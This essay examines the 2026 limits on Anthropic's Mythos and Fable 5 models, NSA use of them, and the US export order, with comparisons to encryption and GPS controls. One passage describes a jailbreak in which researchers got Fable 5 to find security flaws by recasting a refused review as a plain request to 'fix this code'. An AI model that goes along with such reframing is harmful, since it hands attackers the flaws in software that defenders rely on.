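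Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some news reports put the total at about 40 and others at about 50. The lower figure probably leaves out the named partners, because Anthropic later gave a figure of roughly 50.

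Anthropic argued that if the people who maintain software could use Mythos Preview first, they could repair many flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, and some might release them carelessly.

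On this reasoning, a limit can be worthwhile even if it fails within a year. The plan also relied on the strengths Slayton saw in defenders. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but finding flaws protects nobody until someone fixes them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need access to the best tools. At the time, the company expected many rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

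Some people doubted that danger was the real reason for the limit. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, and others speculated that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times. Woodward and Rogoyski describe announcements about dangerous models as one way heavily indebted developers seek attention, and compare them to the old sales technique of spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt.

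AISI's tests answer part of this criticism. They showed that Mythos Preview was better at attacking networks than earlier models, so Anthropic was not making up the danger. The tests can't show whether the company would have released the model widely if it had owned more computers. The choice of partners fits the security explanation fairly well, because a company that only wanted to ration computing power could have raised its prices and sold to anyone. But large software companies are also valuable customers, so the choice doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

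Despite the restrictions, a small group in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to a source and documents described in Lowenkron and Anderson's *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

In its announcement, Anthropic also called the model's abilities another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". No government had ordered the restriction, but Anthropic was open about wanting a state advantage, a motive that had usually come from governments in earlier restrictions.

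### The NSA's reported uses

Nearly all public information about the NSA's use of Mythos Preview comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the agency was using the model, citing two sources, one of whom said that the NSA was among the undisclosed organisations with access. The NSA did not respond to questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to techpartner.news' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

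Axios said it was unclear how the NSA was using Mythos, and that other organisations were mostly using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Within two days, some accounts had left out this uncertainty. Curry (2026), in *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*, wrote that the NSA was scanning its own systems. That may well be true, but the Axios report did not establish it.

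In early June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to help adapt it. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. They expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, though summaries of the article disagree about whether one or two people said this. Curry's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (2026) reports that the agency began with its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and then explored offensive uses.

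Flaws in Microsoft's systems may also be present in foreign networks, because many foreign offices run Windows too. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process should decide whether Microsoft hears about a flaw the agency finds, but no public record shows whether flaws found with Mythos have gone through it.

Anthropic gave other organisations the model for defensive purposes, but if the *Financial Times* was right, the NSA had a state exemption from that restriction. The choice of first partners counts against the idea that the whole arrangement served the agency's hackers. They included Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on most of the computers the NSA might want to enter. Once they repaired a flaw, the agency could no longer use it against an up-to-date machine. An intelligence service concerned only with its own access would have wanted those partners kept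 out, and there are no reports that American officials objected to them.

Britain was more open about having access. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they could use Mythos through AISI. AISI published the results of its tests of the model's dangers, so the public also benefited from the arrangement. Neither the test results nor the statement about access shows whether British intelligence used Mythos for anything except testing and defence.

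### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Meanwhile, the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, was trying to stop doing business with Anthropic. During negotiations over a $200 million contract early in 2026, the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", in effect asking a private company to exempt the government from its restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, and by June two courts had issued contradictory rulings.

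The department argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security, but the NSA, its signals intelligence agency, was reportedly using the most powerful of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the ban did not apply to the NSA. The White House was also negotiating access for other parts of the government in mid-April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

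These actions make it doubtful that officials thought Claude was unsafe to install. Their position was not completely contradictory, because some defence officials said the risk was that Anthropic might withdraw its help when the armed forces needed it. That concern is about losing a capability and has little to do with protecting the public from attackers.

### The objection to 70 more users

In late April Anthropic proposed to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to about 120. White House officials told the company they opposed the plan. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said the reason was security. One of them said some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

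Bloomberg confirmed the opposition with an anonymous administration official on 29 April, but Lowenkron and Anderson attribute the point about computing power only to the *Journal*. That point, the most revealing claim about the government's motives in this case, therefore rests on one unnamed person's account of what some officials thought.

If that account is accurate, the motives were mixed. The security worry was reasonable, since outsiders had already gained unauthorized access and every new user added another possible way in. The other worry was about the government's share of scarce computing power. A hospital or a power company refused access for that reason would have been less safe so that federal agencies could run the model faster. Those agencies might have been defending important systems, so the refusal could still have protected the public overall, but nobody has published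 a comparison of the two effects.

The *Journal* noted that AI companies can give certain customers priority, so officials worried only about their share of computing power could have asked Anthropic to put them first. That makes it somewhat more likely that security, or something else, mattered too. Another possible motive is dislike of Anthropic, which the administration had criticised for employing former Biden officials and for its ties to organisations that donated to liberal causes.

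No report identifies a law that would have let the White House block the plan. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, over twice as many as it had proposed in April. Anthropic described them as additions, which implies a total of about 200, although several news stories gave the total as 150. The company said the decision followed several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, and that each new organisation would have to meet its security requirements first.

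### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On the same day, President Trump signed an order on frontier models, the most advanced ones. He had postponed signing a broader version on 21 May because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him to object (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

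*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system that would work as follows.

1. The agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
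2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

Developers may decline to take part, and the order says that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order did not change the government's existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to issue a binding order.

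As worded, the 30-day period comes before a model's release even to trusted partners, so federal agencies could be the only users outside the company for up to a month. That is more favourable to the government than a review before release, which is how many summaries described it. Anthropic found thousands of unknown flaws with Mythos Preview in a few weeks, so a month would be long enough for the NSA to collect many before Microsoft or a hospital could start looking.

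The order doesn't say that agencies would do this. It mentions requirements on confidentiality, security and "use", but leaves their content to be decided later. Those requirements could limit agencies to testing. The order also doesn't forbid the NSA from using early access for intelligence. A developer could ask for a condition forbidding that, although the Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic's earlier conditions might discourage it from asking.

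The NSA was also to help the Treasury and CISA form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. The agency has the expertise for this, but it would also learn about serious flaws before most users could repair them, which is the conflict of interest that worried the President's Review Group in 2013. Two civilian bodies would share the work, and the order directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Those provisions suggest that the government was not interested only in attack.

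### Motives for the AI controls

Officials publicly defended the chip controls and the diffusion rule on grounds of both safety and American leadership. The June order also openly sought an advantage, referring to "global AI dominance" and to cultivating "advanced AI-enabled capabilities". But it presented early access to models as a way to secure software and did not mention offensive operations. Within days, the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using such a model for attack.

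Internal papers on all these decisions are still secret, and the anonymous sources had their own reasons for talking. The exemptions are better documented, because the order gives federal agencies access first. As in the earlier cases, this is consistent with both a sincere fear of the models and a wish to use them before others could.

Events in the spring of 2026 look a little like the end of the GPS error, when the Pentagon gave up one advantage after securing another. White House officials opposed giving new users access in April but had apparently stopped objecting by 2 June, when the president signed an order that offered the government access before anyone else. However, the early-access system did not yet exist, joining it was voluntary for developers, and Anthropic's security requirements for new users could have resolved the officials' original concern. In October, after the government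 had shown that it could also block access completely, Anthropic went further and let security professionals apply for three levels of access to its most capable models.

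## The June 2026 export order against two AI models and its consequences

In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was a version of Mythos 5, the company's most powerful model, with safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The company switched both off worldwide that night.

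The department acted through an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

### Amazon's warning and the shutdown

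The dispute began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplied it with computing power. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns with senior officials on 11 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. It is unclear why they were testing the model, but one unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it.

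Officials then had several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the problem was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision. A person familiar with the company said officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, while White House officials said they had spent hours asking for its cooperation. Both accounts could be true if the ultimatum came at the end of the calls.

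The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Only US citizens, lawful permanent residents and American organisations could use the models without a licence.

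Anthropic cut off everyone, though it could have tried to keep its American customers. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, pointed out that users can easily disguise their location and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. These are good reasons for a shutdown on the first night. But Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose by making the order's effects much more visible.

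### Whether using a model counts as an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter relied on. The first lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second concerns technology for military intelligence services in a fixed group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used the second provision to restrict every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, and did not say what the models would let a military intelligence service do.

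American export law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and the legal dispute is mostly about whether a model's answer counts as one.

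A person who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back. The model's weights stay on those computers, and the user never sees them. The Commerce Department's past statements make it hard to call this a release. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

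The rules for ordinary software also weaken the government's case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which people mostly can't read. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving him object code is not, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of copying a model from its answers probably shouldn't make sharing those answers a release either.

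The government's best argument is that rivals could copy a model through its answers. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic had itself complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were doing this. If distillation works well enough, a company that sells unlimited answers also gives away much of what makes its model valuable, though much more slowly than if a rival copied the weights.

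Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that a model's answer might itself be an export. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such software might therefore qualify. This avoids the difficulty about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any type of answer, and an answer doesn't exist until someone requests it.

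Congress had apparently doubted that existing law went this far. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted American technology remotely. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that the department lacked the power.

A control on the model weights alone would have been much easier to defend in court, but it would have applied only to Anthropic's own foreign researchers, not to the people the government was worried about. Rozenshtein observed that the government might have needed some of those researchers to fix the problem.

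He thought the government's legal authority was at least plausible. *Harvard Law Review* called it "novel and uncertain". On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington, arguing among other things that the order restricted informational materials, which some federal sanctions law protects. This argument resembles Daniel Bernstein's claim in the 1990s that source code was speech. Bernstein waited four years for an appeals court to agree with him. The government lifted the order against Anthropic a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with little to decide.

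### The rival accounts of the bypass

Anthropic published its version of events on the night of 12 June, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, who sat on the president's science council, gave the government's version the next day.

| Question | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What had Amazon found? | A bypass that Sacks linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon" | A narrow method that revealed a few minor flaws, all known already |
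| Could other models do the same? | An official said no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level | GPT-5.5 and others could find the same flaws without any bypass |
| What did the company do? | It refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model | It saw no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people |
| Why did the order follow? | Officials issued it reluctantly, after Anthropic put its product ahead of safety | The government had misunderstood what it was shown |

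The two sides agreed that Amazon had found some way around the safeguards and that Anthropic had kept the model running, but they disagreed about how dangerous this was. Anthropic said that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. It doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow bypass, and argued that if the government recalled a model for each one, nobody could release any models.

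Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her description, which supports Anthropic on the facts. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to look for security problems but helped when they presented the job as an ordinary repair. It has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws to exploit. Moussouris thought Anthropic could not meaningfully fix this without making the model worse for defenders, who make such requests all the time.

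Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, so she was not a neutral judge. But about 100 security professionals, from companies including Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter making similar points. They wrote that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Other American models and some Chinese ones could do the kind of code review at issue, so the order took a tool from defenders while attackers still had alternatives.

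She also proposed a T-shirt with "fix this code" on one side and "this shirt is a munition" on the other. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back had printed three lines of RSA code on a shirt, with a warning that it was a munition nobody could export, and encouraged people to wear it across the border.

The government could reply that the signers were answering a different question. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between two reasons for controlling a model: that it adds to what attackers can already do, and that it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic and the signers based their argument on the first reason. Hoefer thought there was also a serious case for the second, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that the ability is new may act too late.

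Officials did not consistently take either position. If dangerous abilities were enough to justify control, they should have restricted GPT-5.5 as well. They said they didn't because Mythos was more capable, and the British tests of Mythos Preview give that claim some support. But the method Amazon found produced work that weaker models could also do, and it did not unlock Mythos's ability to plan and carry out a whole attack. The order therefore made sense mainly as a precaution against a worse bypass that someone might find next, an argument that appears in neither the letter nor Sacks's reported account.

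A suspected intrusion may also have prompted the order. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the subject. If the suspicion was true and officials wanted to protect its source, that would explain the vague letter and the choice of a rule about military intelligence, but not why they failed to warn Anthropic, which was best placed to find the intruders and shut them out.

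### The reaction in allied countries

The order treated Britain and France the same as China. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that many allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, which had been available for only three days.

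Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". President Chirac had made the same argument about GPS 25 years earlier, but Philippe and Retailleau had a better example, because the United States had never switched GPS off for its allies and had now cut them off from two AI models without warning. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, instead criticised his own country for putting safety rules ahead of building competitive models.

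The American government had just tried to protect itself from the same kind of dependence. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security told agencies to ensure that no company could, without federal approval, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces relied on. The memorandum was presumably a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A week later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic subject allied governments to the kind of disruption the memorandum was meant to prevent for the United States.

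Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, found the order baffling because the same officials were relaxing controls on advanced chip sales to China. Those chips could help China build its own equivalent of Mythos. A government mainly worried about Chinese cyber capabilities would have had good reason to restrict both the models and the chips.

### The return of the models

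Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington the weekend after the order, and talks continued daily for two weeks. On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex to the letter listed the partners by name. Reddie reported that they included major American firms and government agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model.

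The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the method that Amazon's researchers had found. Within days, some users complained that the model performed worse than before. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would weaken it for defensive work. The complaints are weak evidence that it did, since they measure performance poorly and may have had other causes.

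Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" was a change from Trump's executive order of 2 June, which had offered only a voluntary review. The R Street Institute argued that the letter to Anthropic imposed the compulsory system that the order had ruled out, with less procedure than the voluntary review.

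The order soon affected OpenAI too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), OpenAI "was also asked" to accept this limit. The White House's objection in April to more Mythos users had no known legal force. After 12 June, developers knew that the department could follow such a request with a binding letter.

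One official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before its release, but officials did not publish a definition of that level of capability. Hoefer points out that a federal centre was already testing advanced models under agreements with the main developers, so the government had a way to measure dangerous abilities, but it had no public standard for which results would lead to which restrictions.

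Commenting on the letter, Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that a developer in that position may be tempted to tell the government less. Withholding information about safeguards could be especially harmful, because the government learns about many bypasses only if the companies that find them report them.

### The NSA's loss of access

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cited two anonymous people. One said some analysts had received notice on a Friday that their access would end, and the other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

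An export rule would not normally affect American intelligence officers in Maryland, and the letter's reported terms did not forbid them to use the model. They apparently lost it because Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had a further difficulty. An American official told the defence editor of *The Economist* that their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations.

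These teams evidently valued the model. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The same American official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. If so, the shutdown interrupted a defensive use of the model as well as any offensive uses the NSA had for it.

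The NSA's loss of Mythos 5 makes it less likely that officials wrote the order to reserve Mythos for American spies, but they may not have expected that loss. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the NSA could have kept the model while every foreign government lost it. The loss is therefore better evidence of poor planning than of indifference to the state's advantage. The NSA may also have had access to older versions, which would have reduced the effect of the loss.

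### Motives for the June order

Amazon's role is the best evidence that the alarm was sincere. As a large investor in Anthropic, Amazon stood to lose money if the government shut the models down, so it had little reason to exaggerate. This evidence would be weaker if officials had asked Amazon to look for faults. The quick reversal also fits a safety motive, because the department lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed the safeguards.

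The order's scope fits that motive badly, since an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a Russian one. Officials probably used export law because it was the quickest power available, and it works by limiting what foreigners receive. Those who wanted the model off the market may also have guessed that Anthropic would have to disable it for everyone. Sacks's account supports this, because he said officials had first asked the company to fix or withdraw the model, which would have affected Americans too.

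A more suspicious theory is that the intelligence agencies wanted to stop the public from repairing software flaws that the agencies were exploiting. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes Mark Gubrud's claim that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command "want to save the bugs" for their own use, and doubts it. The theory does have a mechanism, since the disputed request was to repair code, and every repair can close a way into someone's computer. But GPT-5.5 and many other models could make similar repairs, and the government left them on sale. It also let Fable 5 return worldwide within three weeks, which an agency trying to preserve the flaws it used would have had strong reason to oppose.

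In July Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The NSA could have advised informally, but the lack of a review makes it less likely that the order was planned to protect the agency's advantage, or that the government had carefully compared the risk to the public with the harm to defenders.

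Finally, officials may have wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already called the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. An unnamed source told Axios that the company's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", might have helped bring about the controls. Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis, which also didn't help. An expert's politics have no bearing on whether a bypass is dangerous, so if the source was right, something other than safety influenced the decision.

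Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, and said the administration valued Anthropic's technical ability. The limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is also evidence against a campaign aimed at one company, though officials might have extended the treatment to OpenAI partly to answer the charge of favouritism. Ball said he could not tell whether he was looking at "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Both could have played a part, since officials who distrusted the company would have been less willing to accept its assurance that the bypass was minor, and quicker to use the harshest measure they had. On the present evidence, sincere alarm made worse by hostility is more likely than either a plan to protect the NSA's advantage or an invented safety concern.

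Only some of the four tests help check this judgement. The public reason is fairly clear, although it came from Sacks's post on X and not from the letter. It is only partly clear who was exempt. The original terms spared Americans and gave the intelligence agencies no special right, but the relaxation of 26 June put government agencies among the first to get Mythos 5 back. This is consistent with a wish to help defenders of important networks, but also with a wish to restore the government's own capabilities before anyone else's.

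The internal reason for the order remains unknown. The most useful documents would be any evidence of Chinese access and any NSA advice about what the public should be able to do with Fable 5. A written assessment of Amazon's report would also show whether officials had an answer to Moussouris.

Two things changed together by the end of June, so the government's motive is only partly clear. Anthropic improved its safeguards, which reduced the danger as the government saw it. According to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, it also "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases", which gave officials influence over its future models. If the safeguards alone would have satisfied officials, the case for a safety motive is strong. If officials would have kept Fable 5 offline until Anthropic made that commitment, they were also using the order to bargain for control,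 much as the Clinton administration had offered licences for 56-bit encryption to companies that promised to develop key recovery.

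## What the record implies for limits on who may use advanced AI

Critics of limits on AI models can point to the history of encryption, GPS and satellite images. Their argument runs as follows.

1. When officials restricted a technology because of its offense advantage, the restriction often preserved a state advantage.
2. Limits on AI models have the same structure as those restrictions.
3. Limits on AI models will therefore concentrate power in governments and the firms they favour.

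Safety restrictions on technology have often also protected government advantages. In all nine cases compared earlier, a government kept something that others lost or had only in weaker form. But the cases are a skewed sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

History also gives little support to the part of the conclusion about favoured firms. The encryption rules cost American software companies sales, and the resolution limits cost American satellite companies sales too. The firms that did benefit gained little. Some banks got licences for strong encryption, and Space Imaging got a few million dollars for its pictures of Afghanistan. AI limits could favour companies much more, because a handful of developers own the restricted product and choose who may buy it. The precedents don't show an alliance of government and industry, so the case for fearing one over AI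 has to rest mainly on how gated releases work.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Limits on AI partly share the structure of the earlier restrictions. They again exempt the state. The June executive order offers federal agencies early access, and the NSA has reportedly used Mythos for attacks.

Defenders have lost access too, as foreign companies did under the 40-bit rule. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos Preview, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the team behind Mozilla's Firefox browser had fixed 271 bugs found by the model in a single release. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had repaired 97 of them, or about 6 percent. This backlog slightly weakens his complaint about the June order. If repairs are the bottleneck, losing a flaw-finding tool for 18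 days does limited harm, although the same models can also help write the repairs.

The government also does not publish its criteria. Nobody outside the government knew why exported keys could have 40 bits but not 45, and the test for a "covered frontier model" is classified. Krikorian complained that the June order came with no published threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest it.

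The analogy with encryption fails because a cipher hides messages but can't help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, whereas a capable AI model can help either to attack a network or to repair it. The best evidence of the danger is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much stronger security than the one AISI had used in the spring, and its builders left no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models took control of the protected research systems in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, failed every time.

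Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and they worked out new techniques and built their own tools. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' main password protections was off. A badly configured router also let the models reach internal services more easily than the testers had intended. The test shows that the danger officials describe is more than a pretext, even if they also have other aims, but it doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended bank.

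A technology can be dangerous even when officials have other motives for restricting it. The Pentagon wanted to keep its advantage in GPS, but a GPS-guided missile would still have been dangerous in an enemy's hands. This history of mixed motives is a reason to distrust what officials say about a danger, and independent tests are a way to check their claims.

Unlike published code, a hosted model runs only on its developer's computers, so the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in one evening, while no government could recall Philip Zimmermann's program PGP once it had spread around the world. Supporters of AI limits can fairly say that these have a better chance of working than the limits on encryption did. But a limit that works also excludes people more completely. Under the 1990s rules, a foreign company still got a program with weak encryption, while a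 foreign user of Fable 5 on 13 June got nothing. The possibility of withdrawal therefore strengthens both the case that AI limits can protect people and the case that they can concentrate power.

Limits on who may use advanced AI could concentrate power for as long as outsiders can't get a comparable model elsewhere, but it is too strong to conclude that they will.

### Kimi K3 and the life of a limit

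The Beijing developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a good guide to how far Kimi K3 trailed the restricted models. It reached step 17 on average in the 32-step network simulation that AISI had used for Mythos Preview, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

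Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. It had much more difficulty writing attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine and never achieved the most serious result, which is running code of its own choosing.

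The preliminary assessment probably understates how useful Kimi K3 would be to a criminal compared with its American rivals. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might well prefer a weaker model that helps to a stronger one that refuses. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights, so nobody can withdraw the model now.

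Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Less than four months later, anyone with enough computers could run a model that sometimes completed the same simulated attack. The table compares this with the older limits.

| Limit | Time in force | What outsiders could get meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 40-bit keys in exported software | 1992 to January 2000, with some relief from the end of 1996 | PGP from 1991, and at least 167 strong foreign products by June 1999 |
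| GPS error | March 1990 to May 2000, with a break of about ten months | Differential corrections, which were widespread by 1995 |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | From April 2026, with a safeguarded public successor after nine weeks | Kimi K3, which could sometimes complete the same network attack but not the hardest browser attacks |
| June export order | 18 days | GPT-5.5 and other models, for the code repairs in dispute |

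The limits on encryption and GPS stayed in force for years after determined outsiders had found a way around them. How long a rule lasts is therefore a poor measure of how long it works, and an AI rule could easily stay in force even longer after it stops working.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Using a different measure, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

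These lags describe how long any one ability stays restricted. Under a policy of always restricting the newest model, the people with access would move to a better model each time outsiders caught up. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, and open models stay four to seven months behind, people with the newest closed models will always be able to complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open models can complete. Restricting each new model could therefore preserve an advantage indefinitely, even if no single restriction lasted a year, whereas the GPS error preserved a fixed advantage that engineers could eventually cancel.

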